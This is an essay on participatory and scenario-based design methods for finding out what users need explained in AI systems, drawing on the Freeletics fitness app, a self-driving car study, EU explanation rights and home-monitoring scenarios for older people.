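# Participatory and scenario-based design methods for finding out what users need explained in AI systems

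## Why designers ask what to explain before how to explain it

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and designs that help people understand what an AI system does and why. Much of the field develops techniques for producing explanations. A smaller body of work focuses on finding out what users need to know, which a team must do before it can explain a system to them. Most of this work is in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and most of its methods come from two older design traditions. In participatory design, people who will use a system or are affected by it help make the design decisions. In scenario-based design, designers work from short stories about people using a system, usually before the system exists.

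A fitness app might ask a user for her height, weight, goal and the number of days she can train, then generate a training plan and keep revising it. One Monday the plan is far lighter than the week before, and the app doesn't explain why. Malin Eiband's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (2019), describes a commercial app that worked much like this in 2017. Interviews revealed that some users had gone through a whole week's schedule in a single day. They had no trouble operating the app, but they didn't understand why it had given them such a relaxed-looking workout.

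Our user might want to know whether the light week is deliberate, whether the app has misjudged her, or where she can report a sore knee. A developer at the company wants to know which inputs produced the drop and whether it is a bug. A regulator would more likely ask what personal data goes into the plans and whether some groups of people get worse ones. One explanation probably wouldn't work for all of them. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas sort the audiences for explanations into four groups: data science teams, the people who operate a system, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who check it. They write that most XAI research up to then had served the data scientists.

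### Needs, mental models and kinds of explanation

An explanation need is something a person doesn't yet know about a system but must know to reach a goal with it. The idea comes from the psychology of problem solving, which Eiband applies to everyday software by treating missing knowledge as the barrier between a person and their goal. The person may need to know how an input relates to an output (does reporting an injury change the training plan?), how parts of the system affect each other (does past performance determine the fitness level, and does that level determine the plan?), or which steps lead to the result they want.

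Under this definition, idle curiosity about an algorithm doesn't count as a need, and a person can have a need without noticing it. Someone who crams a week of training into a day may be content, and if an interviewer asks what she would like explained, she may well answer "nothing". So elicitation, which means drawing out people's needs through interviews, workshops, surveys, scenarios or other means, can't consist only of asking people what they want to know.

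A person using a fitness app has a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves, which may be incomplete or wrong. She might believe that the app looks only at her own workouts, when it also compares her with other people at her level. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, treat such models as something each person builds from earlier experience and assumptions. If that is right, two people with the same app and the same workout plan can need different explanations.

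Explanations also differ in scope. In the technical literature, a "local" explanation covers one output and answers a question like "why is this week light?", while a "global" one covers the whole system and answers a question like "how does the app make plans?". In the CERRE report, Maxwell and Dumas point out that the right local explanation depends heavily on circumstances such as how much time the person has, how expert she is and what is at stake in the decision.

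Two techniques for explaining single outputs are very common. The first, feature attribution, scores each input by how much it pushed the output up or down. For the light week, it might show that recent performance mattered a lot and body weight hardly at all.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, if she had rated her last session as easy, the plan would have been harder. This gives her something to act on if she can make the change, but it doesn't explain most of how the system works.

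### Two decisions

Designers should decide what to explain first because the content largely determines which forms of explanation are worth considering. Deciding how to explain it means choosing a form, such as a sentence or a chart, and a place in the interface, such as beside the plan or behind a menu. If people need to know that light weeks are deliberate, one line of text under the plan is enough, and no attribution method is necessary. If they need to tell the system about a sore knee, a button is probably the answer.

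Now suppose the team starts from the other end. A data scientist has a feature attribution library that works with the model, so the team runs it and gets a bar chart of inputs for every plan. The designers then discuss colours, wording and whether the chart belongs on the plan screen or one tap away. This is all sensible work on how to explain. But nobody ever chose what to explain; the library settled it by default. The chart answers the question "which inputs weighed most in this plan?", and the user was wondering whether she may do tomorrow's session today. It can be accurate, tidy and even popular, and still leave her exactly where she was. (Toolkits and decision trees for data scientists help a team pick a better technique, but they mostly start at the point where someone has already decided that a technique is the answer.)

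There is some evidence that research on explanation and users' needs have differed. Much of the research had focused on why a system makes a suggestion. Eiband reports an analysis of app store reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, with a follow-up survey. People wanted explanations, though they wanted control more, and they mainly asked for a fuller description of the suggestion itself, more than an account of how the system had arrived at it. Netflix users, for example, wanted to know more about a film so that they could judge it themselves, and cared less about a personal matching score. These findings don't necessarily apply to a bank or a hospital, because a bad suggestion in a consumer app may only waste an evening, while a person refused a loan may care a great deal about why.

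*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above opens with garbled words. It should read: "The finding may not carry over to a bank or a hospital: these are consumer apps where a bad suggestion costs an evening, and a person refused a loan may care about the 'why' a great deal."*

A list of user questions may not show what users need explained, because researchers sometimes write the questions themselves. Such questions are guesses until someone checks them. For their 2021 review, Eiband and colleagues coded 222 papers by the questions that each paper attributed to users, such as "Why did the system do X?" or "How can I correct system errors?". They note that the questions did not always come from actual users.

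In practice, designers don't follow this order strictly. Some models can't provide some kinds of content in a form readers can understand, such as the raw weights of a neural network, and people often can't tell what they want explained until they have seen an example. Designers therefore consider techniques early, to learn what is feasible and to give users examples to respond to. Putting content first only requires that a need justify the technique.

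### Two design traditions

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, with trade unions. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, whose members faced new computer systems for planning and controlling their work. The aim was for workers to learn enough about the systems to bargain over them. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the 1980s, researchers in the UTOPIA project went further and designed new tools for newspaper production together with members of the Nordic graphic workers' unions. They built mock-ups from cheap materials such as cardboard and plywood, so that typographers could act out a working day with equipment that did not exist yet.

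These projects were motivated partly by the political argument that people should have a say in systems that will change their work. There was also a practical argument for involving workers, who know things about their work that designers don't and can often show what they could never put into words in an interview. Users have to give time, share their knowledge and be somewhat willing to contradict experts. Designers have to give up some of their authority and present technical options in a form that laypeople can judge, which is hard when the system is a plan generator whose inner workings those people have never seen. The practical argument still applies to a workshop with app users, but the political one mostly doesn't, because no union represents the participants.

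Scenario-based design came out of American HCI research in the 1990s, mainly the work of John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson. A scenario in their sense has a setting, a person with a goal, and a sequence of actions and events. In their textbook *Usability Engineering* (2002), designers first study current practice and write problem scenarios about it. They then rewrite the scenarios in stages, deciding what people will do with the new system, then what information it will display, then how each action will work in detail. They also write "claims", which pair a feature with its likely good and bad consequences for the person. For the fitness app, a claim might be that automatic revision saves the user planning but leaves her unable to tell a rest week from a mistake, and that downside largely identifies what she needs explained.

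Scenario-based design requires less of users than participatory design does. Users may only have to let designers watch and interview them, and perhaps comment on a draft. Designers, in turn, must describe a particular person in a particular situation and write down the flaws in their own ideas. A scenario can be vivid and plausible but rest on a false guess about what the user already knows, so designers have good reason to test scenarios with real users, and many teams do combine the two approaches. XAI researchers have since adopted both. Eiband and colleagues published a five-stage participatory process in 2018, and Christine Wolf adapted scenarios to explanation needs in 2019.

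### Owed or useful

Why explain anything to users at all? Eiband, Schneider and Buschek (2018), in *Normative vs Pragmatic*, distinguish two answers. On the normative view, people are owed an explanation, for ethical and legal reasons, even where an inexplicable system would give better results. On the pragmatic view, an explanation should help people use the system, and one that gets in their way has failed. The two views lead to quite different designs:

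| Design dimension | Normative view | Pragmatic view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Thorough understanding | Effective use |
| Source of the content | An expert's mental model | Experts' and users' mental models together |
| Presentation | Videos, plots, interactive exploration, a contact option | Markers, annotations, details on demand |
| Level of detail | Comprehensive | An overview |
| Place | A separate view, such as a help page | Inside the main interface |
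| Timing | Before or after the main task | During the task |
| Subject | The algorithms in general | A specific case, such as one recommendation |

The row on content matters most here. If the expert's model is the standard, a team can decide what to explain without talking to users, because it only has to describe how the system works, completely and readably. On the pragmatic view, the team has to talk to users, because the useful content depends on what they don't know or have wrong.

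Eiband and colleagues challenge the normative case for explanations by asking why software should be held to a higher standard than cars, which most people don't understand either. They tentatively answer that drivers could in principle look up how a car works, while users of most intelligent systems can't. Having that option may matter more than the quality of the explanation, and may be enough to create a kind of background trust. But they also expect that very few people would ever open a separate help page. Theirs is a position paper and offers no data for either point. They combine the two views, treating the right to an explanation as the minimum and usable integration as a harder, additional task.

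The main legal basis for the normative view is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, Article 21 lets them object to some uses of their data, and Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers long disputed whether these articles create a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the point in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It added that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough,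 and suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual one and covers much less than the comprehensive account in the table's normative column.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text on RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* page. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring and credit. It must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a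 Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because it is narrow and overshadowed by the GDPR.

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies in practice before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. One can argue that Annex III identifies the systems well enough by itself, or that the right covers no systems until December 2027, and the amending text does not resolve this. The regulation leaves the GDPR unaffected, but the European Commission proposed separate changes to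 the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22, so it is worth checking the current version before relying on its exact wording.

The woman with the light training week probably gets nothing from either right, because a workout plan has no legal effect on her and fitness coaching is not an Annex III area. If anyone explains the plan to her, it will be because the explanation helps her train. A refused loan applicant does have a right to a "meaningful" explanation, but the law doesn't specify what would be meaningful to her. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, contains one test, which is that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To meet it, a lender would have to find out what missing knowledge keeps applicants from challenging a refusal.

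## A fitness app and a self-driving car: comparing what experts and users know

In *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (2018), Malin Eiband, Hanna Schneider and colleagues suggested finding out what users don't know about a system by comparing their mental model of it with that of the experts who build and run it. Whatever appears only in the experts' model is a candidate for explanation, and users then choose among the candidates. The researchers developed this process with Freeletics, a Munich company whose fitness app writes training plans through a digital "Coach". Mark Bilandzic, one of the paper's six authors, worked for the company.

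### Why companies had ignored earlier advice

By 2018, researchers had been calling for more transparent intelligent systems for about thirty years and had published guidelines and prototypes. Companies had adopted very little of this work, apart from the short labels that many sites put beside a recommendation. Eiband's team suggest four reasons. The guidelines were often too abstract to apply to a complicated product. Some required things a real product couldn't provide, such as a lot of screen space for explanations. As far as the team knew, nobody had worked out how to add explanations to an existing interface. And some algorithms, including neural networks, might never be fully explainable. Adding explanations would therefore certainly take a company effort, with no obvious benefit.

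The paper offers these four reasons as possibilities and doesn't cite a survey of companies. Secrecy isn't among them, which is a little odd, because the paper states on the same page that companies may want to comply with the law without revealing the details of their algorithms. It predicted that the GDPR would put firms under much more pressure.

It's unclear whether the pressure had much effect. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, still describe the workings of everyday apps, such as weather forecasts and sleep trackers, as often opaque. Schor, Norval and colleagues, in *Mind The Gap*, write that designers often don't know how to make an algorithmic system transparent in practice, which is close to the problem Eiband's team set out to solve.

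### The five stages at Freeletics

At each stage of the process, the "transparency team", which is responsible for adding the explanations, works with either other employees of the company or users. The methods suggested for each stage are examples, and a team can use others instead.

| Stage | Who joins the transparency team | Suggested methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert mental model | Employees | Workshops, interviews |
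| User mental model | Users | Online surveys, hypothetical scenarios, semi-structured interviews, problem-solving tasks, drawing tasks |
| Target mental model | Users | In-depth interviews, focus groups, hypothetical scenarios, card sorting |
| Iterative prototyping | Employees | Focus groups, workshops, brainstorming, design guidelines, rough and polished prototypes |
| Evaluation | Users | Interviews, problem-solving tasks, hypothetical scenarios, thinking aloud, questionnaires |

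To build the **expert mental model**, the team asks employees what the system does "to the best of our knowledge", which parts of that they can explain, and what an expert's mental model of it would look like. The name is slightly misleading, because the term here means a hypothetical *user's* model that contains every key component of the algorithm, not an engineer's documentation. Key components can be inputs, outputs, relations between the two, or steps in the calculation. Building the model usually means simplifying the real logic.

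At Freeletics the team did this in workshops with employees. Besides producing the model, this stage should give everyone on the transparency team the same understanding of how the app collects and processes data, and a shared vocabulary for it. If a designer and a developer mean different things by "fitness level", the explanation they write together will probably confuse people.

The team next identifies the **user mental model**, which is how users understand the system from its current interface, and compares it with the expert model. The team then produces a single "blueprint" of what users know and a record of where it deviates from the expert model. Schneider used drawing tasks, quizzes and interviews for this in *Designing for Empowerment* (2018), a doctoral thesis that includes the Freeletics project. In a drawing task, participants sketch how they think the system works and explain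 the sketch as they draw. Schneider found it hard to put the instructions into participants' own language and to keep people from feeling tested, or stupid for not being experts.

Eiband repeats design researcher Donald Norman's warning that you can't learn someone's mental model just by asking. People can't put everything they know into words, don't always act on what they believe, and tend to tell researchers what they think researchers want to hear. This is a good reason to include problem-solving tasks. If a team asks a participant to get an easier workout out of the app and watches what she tries, it may discover a belief she would never have mentioned.

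The Freeletics users trusted the Coach too much and wanted to understand better how it worked. The company's page *AI and algorithms* contains an even clearer example of a wrong mental model. Users asked so often whether they could talk to the Coach that the company published a help article explaining that it isn't a real person. Freeletics presents this as a compliment to its technology. I expect a safety-minded designer would be more concerned, since a user who thinks a trainer reads her comments may assume that someone will notice if she reports a bad injury.

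Users define the target mental model by deciding what should be explained. The team asks them which key components they want to see in the interface and how interested they are in the algorithm's reasoning, since they may have little interest in it. Users then look at the components missing from their current understanding and pick the ones they find most relevant, interesting and helpful, in as much detail as they like. Card sorting suits this well. The team writes each component on a card, and users sort the cards by how useful the components seem.

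The resulting target mental model combines what users already know with the missing components they chose. It will normally be smaller than the expert model, as Eiband intends. She describes the aim as "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough.

Once the content is settled, the team moves to **iterative prototyping**, working out how the interface could bring users to the target model and where the explanations could go. Employees rejoin the process at this point because the design has to follow the company's style rules and fit the app's existing sequence of screens.

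The result at Freeletics was a set of short texts and animations inside the app, including one about the user's performance level. They covered the suggested training plan, the data behind it and how those data had affected it. The team kept to information that would help people train more efficiently or avoid injuries. Eiband classes this design as passive, meaning users receive information but can't correct the system through it. Our user with the light week might learn from such a text how the app had rated her performance, but she couldn't use it to correct a wrong rating.

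The table's row for prototyping doesn't include users, so the process is less participatory than the UTOPIA project, in which typographers helped build the mock-ups of their own tools. Here, users choose the content and later test the result, while the company's people design everything in between. That seems a reasonable division of labour for a phone app with a settled visual style, though users see a bad idea only after somebody has built it.

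During evaluation, the team elicits users' mental models again, this time showing users the prototype, and checks how the models have changed and whether they match the target. If they don't match, the team goes back to prototyping.

Eiband counts 40 participants in the Freeletics project and classes its data as qualitative. The case is therefore decent evidence that a company can carry out the process on a real product, but weak evidence about how much anyone's understanding improved. Comparing users' understanding with the target shows whether they learned what they had asked to learn, but not whether the target was the right one. A team could reach its target fully without helping users train better or hurt themselves less often, which was the purpose of the explanations.

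### A made-up example

Suppose the company behind our user's fitness app holds its workshops and produces an expert model with eight components.

| Component of the expert model | Users know it already | Users choose it | In the target | Users know it after the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stated goal shapes the plan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| The number of free days shapes the plan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
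| Height and weight shape the plan | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Recent performance sets a fitness level, which sets the difficulty | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The app schedules a light week after several hard ones | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings after a session change the next one | No | No | No | No |
| Records of similar users affect the plan | No | No | No | No |
| Reporting an injury removes some exercises | No | No | No | No |

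Users know three of the eight components and choose two more, so the target has five. The team builds a prototype and tests it. Users now understand the light weeks but still don't know that a fitness level exists, so they know four of the five target components. The team keeps the same five components and returns to prototyping to try another way of showing the fitness level, perhaps as a label on the plan itself instead of a paragraph behind a menu.

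The table has no row for false beliefs. Some users may also think that a human trainer reads their ratings, and they could still think so after learning all five components of the target. The team will have recorded this belief as a deviation when it drew up the user mental model. But Eiband describes the target as an addition to what users know, and teaching them two more facts doesn't correct a false belief. A careful team would also list the beliefs that users need to drop.

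"Users know three" is also a simplification. Some people will know six components and some will know one. Schneider had earlier surveyed 643 people about working out with the Freeletics coach and found three distinct groups, which differed in the beliefs that motivated them. Motivation isn't understanding, but the result makes me doubt that one blueprint fits everybody. (It would also be surprising if the people who thought the Coach was human drew the same diagram as everyone else.)

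Averaging users into one blueprint can hide differences that matter. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied how people reacted to explanations of a system that detects emotions. Transparency helped those who had no model of how the system worked, but people who already had one could fixate on the system's flaws and lose confidence in it. Lower confidence may be what users who overtrust a fitness coach need, but a team with only one blueprint wouldn't anticipate it.

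### The car that stops at a green light

A self-driving car may brake when its passenger can't see why. *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) applied the process to this kind of situation, for cars that can drive without human help in at least some conditions. The study concentrated on what to explain and left most of the work on how to explain it for later. Heinrich Hussmann co-wrote both this paper and the Freeletics one, so the study isn't an independent test of the method.

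The expert mental model came from eight interviews, in which the experts divided the system into perception, deliberation and action. Perception covers sensors, object detection, maps and locating the car. Deliberation covers predicting how the surroundings will change and planning a route and a trajectory, the exact path the car will drive next. Action covers vehicle control and the interface for the people inside.

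One expert thought that a model of the environment would be enough for most passengers, and one statement from the interviews was that trajectory planning is "too complex for normal users". The experts didn't believe that ordinary people would want a deep look at the algorithms, but they did think that a car should apologise when it makes a mistake.

Sixteen people then took part in a driving simulator study. Twelve were men, and the average age was somewhere between 20 and 30. The researchers told them that the car was driving itself and gave them a video to watch, in which they had to count people, so that they would be about as attentive as a real passenger. Everyone went through two situations, and half the participants got them in the opposite order:

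- In a forest, the car slows down because a deer is standing behind a tree and might run into the road.
- In a town, the car stops at a green light because it has learned over a data connection that an emergency vehicle may cross the junction.

After each situation, the researchers asked participants what had happened and what the car had done. They then showed them a simplified picture of the scene with nine visual components: the car's predicted movement, its planned route, the objects it had recognised, the predicted movement of those objects, context information from outside sources, symbols for the sensors involved, the range of the sensors, surroundings such as houses and trees, and infrastructure such as the road and traffic lights. Participants used a tablet to remove whatever they didn't need in order to understand the situation. The researchers then asked them again what had happened.

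People cared most about the recognised objects and their predicted movement. They kept the sensor symbols least often, and Wiegand and colleagues suspect that the symbols weren't intuitive.

The researchers measured understanding with a standard three-level scale of situation awareness. At the lowest level, a person perceives the elements of the scene (the light was green and the car stopped). At the second, she understands how they are connected, and at the highest, she can predict what might happen next (an ambulance could come round the corner and hit us). Participants reached higher levels after seeing the explanation than before. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001 on a test that compares each person's two scores), but the paper doesn't give the average gain.

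I don't think we can learn much about the method from this result. There was no comparison group, and people answered the same questions before and after looking at a picture that contained the answer. Before seeing it, nobody could have known about an emergency vehicle that was out of sight. The rise in scores shows that people could read the display, which is worth knowing, but a display with a lot of unnecessary content might also have raised them. Everyone started from all nine components, so we can't tell from the scores which ones helped.

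In her later doctoral thesis, Wiegand notes that situation awareness is difficult to measure and describes an established technique in which researchers black out the simulation at arbitrary moments and question the driver about the scene. Using this technique on later events in the same drive could have shown whether the explanations made passengers better at reading traffic. In the study, participants could also examine the picture for as long as they wanted because they never had to take over driving.

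### How the car's target model departs from the original

Wiegand and colleagues say they follow Eiband's method, and nominally they do, but their changes affect what researchers can learn from it.

Before the simulator study, 20 people filled in a questionnaire comparing ways to present an explanation, including text, speech, statistics, sensor data and real-world images. They preferred a model of the environment, so the researchers adopted that format before settling the content. All nine components that participants later chose from could be drawn in such a model. This ruled out a spoken sentence such as "an ambulance is coming", although that might have been all that anyone wanted to know at the green light.

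They also built the target differently. At Freeletics, the target was what users knew plus what they chose from the things they didn't know. The car's target was the components in both the experts' and the users' models, minus those that users rated as less important. The difference is easy to miss because the paper's summary describes the target as the users' model with expert components added. But requiring a component to be in both models excludes anything users had never heard of, and finding such things was the main reason for comparing the models.

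The treatment of the sensors shows how much judgement went into the selection. Participants rarely kept the sensor symbols, but the researchers included sensors in the target because so many people had mentioned them when describing how an autonomous car works. That is defensible under Eiband's definition, in which the target includes what users already know. But the researchers left out the map, the combining of sensor data and the environment model, which should have stayed under the same definition because users had mentioned them too.

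On one point, the study does support asking users directly. An expert had said that trajectory planning was too complex for normal users, but participants brought it up themselves when they described how a self-driving car works. Mentioning it doesn't show that they understood it, though. Some participants also overrated the technology, and one wrote that such a car "is able to foresee dangers".

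A list of components may be the wrong way to compare what experts and users know. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) report in their title, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, that people explain such cars by what the cars are trying to do, as in "It stopped to let the ambulance through." The experts' model covered sensors, predictions and plans but had no obvious place for a purpose, so a team comparing models component by component could easily miss the explanation a passenger would find most natural.

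### Writing down a system that keeps changing

The expert mental model assumes that employees can describe the algorithm, which is hard when the system learns. Freeletics says its Coach adapts every session to the user's feedback and to factors such as age, gender and fitness level. In an interview with Fit Tech, the company added that the algorithm draws on anonymised training data from millions of users and looks for similarities between them. Our user's plan could therefore change because of what other people did last month, in ways that nobody in a workshop could have predicted.

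The method requires only an account of what happens "to the best of our knowledge" and a list of the key components "as far as possible". Eiband addresses the problem more directly elsewhere, writing that a system that evolves with its data has no ground truth to compare users' models with, or only a rather abstract one. The Freeletics project team avoided this problem by treating the app's behaviour as fixed at one point in time. She calls that an inherent limitation and accepts it because it made a controlled comparison possible.

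How much this limitation matters depends on how general the components are. "Your ratings change your next session" will probably stay true through every update, while "If you rate a session as too hard, the next one has a tenth fewer repetitions" could be false within a week. The general statements last longer, but they don't explain why *this* week is light. A practical solution is to use the workshop to decide which kinds of fact to explain, and have the software fill in the current values. For example, an explanation of the performance level can keep the same text while the software updates the level.

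This won't help where the system has no steps that people can name. Wiegand's experts could list perception, planning and control because they were describing a car built from those parts. Some researchers have trained a single neural network to turn camera images into steering. Such a car has no separate trajectory planner, so an expert model that included one would be wrong, however well passengers learned it. Eiband's team named neural networks as one reason companies might hold back, and their process doesn't remove that obstacle.

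### The company goes first

Employees help write the expert model before any users are involved, and one question at that stage is what the company can explain. The paper openly states that the model may take the protection of intellectual property into account. Anything the company removes at that stage is left out of the card sorting, where users choose freely among the remaining items but cannot tell what is missing.

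If Freeletics had treated its use of similar users' data as a trade secret, the expert model in the example would have had seven components. (There is no sign that it did, and the company has discussed this use publicly.) Users would have chosen two of the missing four, the evaluation would have had the same result, and nobody outside the company would have known that the plans depended partly on other people's data.

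Eiband replies that a process for real products has to satisfy everyone involved. Users want to understand the system without getting too much information, companies want to keep their algorithms secret, and designers have limited space. A company would never have agreed to a method that ignored its interests, and the transparency team would then have learned nothing about how the algorithm works. I find this fairly convincing for a fitness app. Eiband herself limits the argument to everyday systems where little is at stake. For something like medical diagnosis, she thinks the normative view, that people are owed a full explanation, may be the better guide.

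She also recognizes that a company can misuse explanations, and in a thought experiment she describes "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive people for someone else's benefit. One is an explanation so long and technical that nobody reads it, and another uses the reason for a recommendation to advertise more products. Neither involves leaving a component out, though, and the process has no check against that. As a simple check, the transparency team could first write the complete expert model, then mark what the company wants to withhold and why, so that an auditor could at least review those omissions.

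### Choosing among facts one doesn't know

In the made-up example, users left out the fact that reporting an injury removes some exercises. Most of them weren't injured, so the card looked dull. It is the most useful of the eight cards for our user with the sore knee, but a workshop of a dozen people may not include anyone like her.

The problem gets worse when people overtrust the system, as Freeletics users did. A user who believes that the Coach is nearly infallible has little reason to choose an explanation of where it goes wrong. Freeletics users said they wanted to understand the app better, but a general wish to know more doesn't make someone a good judge of which facts they need.

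The authors reply that card sorting and hypothetical scenarios give users the facts they lack, so that they can react to something specific. On Eiband's pragmatic view, users are also the right people to judge what counts as good support, even if an expert would have chosen differently. Both points have some force, but a user can read a fact on a card without learning when it will matter, and what interests her is only a clue to what she needs.

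Other researchers have tried to prepare people better before they choose. For *This is Transparency to Me* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, worked with 30 casual social media users to find out what they wanted companies to tell them about recommendation algorithms. It ran design activities meant to get participants to reflect on their needs before it drew up guidelines for what a company's transparency report should contain. This approach gives people time to discover that they care about something, but people can't learn from it what it would be like to have an injury.

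The car study has a better idea, despite its other weaknesses. Participants saw the complete explanation for a situation they had just experienced and then removed what they hadn't needed, so they knew what they were rejecting. Their choices still depend on which situations the researchers pick, because context information that is vital at the green light may be unnecessary in the forest. But a fitness company could do something similar by taking users through a light week, an injury and a plateau, and asking after each which facts they could have done without.

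Designers can also make the choice for users. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) proposes MIND-X, a six-step process, and illustrates it with a system for spotting fake reviews. Like the Freeletics process, MIND-X separates what to explain from how to explain it. But its designers study how people think about the task, such as judging whether a review is genuine, rather than how they think the software works. The system then translates its reasoning into those terms and adjusts the wording and detail for different groups. This avoids both the single blueprint and the uninformed choice. However, designers may take the users' model from earlier research, in which case the people who will use the system have no say in its design.

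All of these choices are easier when the product exists. Eiband's team ask what mental model users have formed from the *current* interface, and Freeletics had plenty of users who had formed one. Wiegand's participants described autonomous cars in general, so their models came from what they had heard or imagined. A team designing something entirely new would have even less to compare with the expert model, and would have to work out what people will need to understand before anyone has used the product.

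## Monitoring older people at home: Wolf's explainability scenarios

*Explainability scenarios* (Wolf, 2019) proposes a way to plan explanations before a product exists. A team writes a short story about someone using the product and looks for points where that person wouldn't know how to interpret it. Wolf argues that XAI techniques had improved, but that it was still hard to understand what people would need once a system was running in a complex setting. She uses scenario-based design to help designers foresee those needs, and calls the resulting stories explainability scenarios. Her case study is the monitoring of older people who live at home.

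Researchers call the aim of such monitoring "ageing in place", which means living safely and independently in one's own home into old age. Sensors can help because relatives who live far away can use them to check whether all is well.

Some explanation needs in such a home appear only after the system is installed. Suppose a sensor raises an alert when nobody has moved for a while. An engineer can measure in advance how often the alert is right, but can't learn from testing the model that a son will get the alert in the middle of a meeting, or that his mother will be annoyed if he sends the neighbour round again. Those circumstances determine what he has to know.

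Wolf and Ringland (2020) returned to home monitoring a year later in *Designing Accessible, Explainable AI (XAI) Experiences*. In their case, the older adult, her adult children, healthcare providers and the administrators of a care facility all deal with the same system. They differ in technical skill, how much attention they can spare and what they want to know. Their needs also change, sometimes in opposite directions, so an explanation that suits two people at first could later suit neither. For example, a carer who has used the system for a year may want deeper explanations, while the older person may need simpler ones as her cognitive abilities decline.

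### Turning a story into requirements

A team could put Wolf's idea into practice in four steps:

1. Choose a setting and the people in it, including those who never touch the system but receive its messages.
2. Write a story of use that gives each person a goal and includes an output that somebody has to act on.
3. Mark every moment at which someone has to make sense of an output before they can go on.
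4. For each moment, write down what the person would have to know and whether they know it already. Anything missing is an explanation need, and the team rewrites it as a requirement for the design.

The fourth step keeps out facts that would merely be nice to know.

Kampel, Gallistl and von Laufenberg, in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI in Long-Term Care*, describe depth sensors that care providers already mount on ceilings. The sensors continuously monitor residents' posture and movement and raise an alert when they detect a predefined fall pattern. The story below is an illustration, not one of Wolf's scenarios, and it assumes cruder sensors in a private flat.

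> Ruth is 83 and lives alone. At 2.40 one night she goes to the bathroom and stays sitting on the edge of the bath because her hip hurts. At 3.05 a tablet in the hall lights up with the words "Unusual inactivity. Contacts notified." Ruth reads them on her way back to bed. A phone alert about "unusual inactivity" has woken her daughter Anna, who lives two hours away. Anna rings her mother's mobile, which is in the kitchen with the sound off. Marek, the night nurse of a home-care service, sees three alerts, with Ruth's marked "high". He can reach only one flat in the next half hour.

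All three people are responding to the same event, but each is missing something different.

| Person | Goal | Missing knowledge | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Stop people from worrying or coming out for nothing | Who received the alert, and how to call it off | The tablet names the people alerted and offers a way to tell them she is all right |
| Anna | Decide whether to call an ambulance | Whether the system detected a fall or only a lack of movement | The alert gives the time and room of the last movement and states that the sensors can't recognise a fall |
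| Marek | Choose which client to visit first | Why this alert ranks above the other two | The list shows how the night differs from Ruth's usual nights and how often similar alerts were false |

Only Marek needs anything like an explanation of how the model reaches its output. Ruth needs to know what the software does with that output, and Anna needs to know what the sensors can't do. A team that began with a feature attribution library would probably have helped Marek a little but not Ruth or Anna.

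The story also shows that Anna's need for an explanation can conflict with her mother's privacy. To meet that need, the system has to tell Anna that Ruth spent 25 minutes in the bathroom, which Ruth may consider none of her daughter's business. The process that Eiband's team used at Freeletics produces one blueprint for one group of users, so it wouldn't show this conflict. A team could run the process separately with residents, relatives and nurses, but it would then have three lists of missing components and might still not notice that explaining something to one person can reveal private information about another.

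Scenarios can also cover change over time. A second version of this one could be set six months later, after the system has sent nine false alerts. Anna has started to sleep through them, so she now needs to know how tonight's alert differs from the previous nine. Ruth has become forgetful and needs a reminder of what the tablet is for. The team can write this version in an afternoon. To get the same information by studying users' mental models, it would have to install the system, wait six months and go back to the users.

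Discovering a need this early is also much cheaper. If Ruth must be able to call off an alert from the bathroom, a tablet in the hall is the wrong device, and the team can learn that before it buys several hundred.

### Stories can't contradict their authors

One objection is that everything about Ruth's night is invented, including what she doesn't know. In the story, she worries about her daughter's sleep, which leads to a requirement about calling off the alert. If she had instead been furious that the system had contacted anyone at all, the same four steps would have led to a different requirement. A scenario is limited to what its writer thinks of, whereas a comparison of mental models involves real users who can surprise the team, as did the Freeletics users who thought their Coach was human.

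Showing a scenario to real people helps, but it can still miss problems. Compagna and Kohlbacher, in *Adopting scenario-based design to increase the acceptance of technology innovations*, report on a three-year project that brought service robots into a German nursing home. They repeat an older warning that scenarios not based on good data express users' needs no better than engineers' own musings. To avoid this, the developers drew scenarios as a series of pictures with short captions, adjusted them several times with the people in the home, and then tested two robots there in two one-week pilots. The pilots revealed problems that nobody had seen in the drawings.

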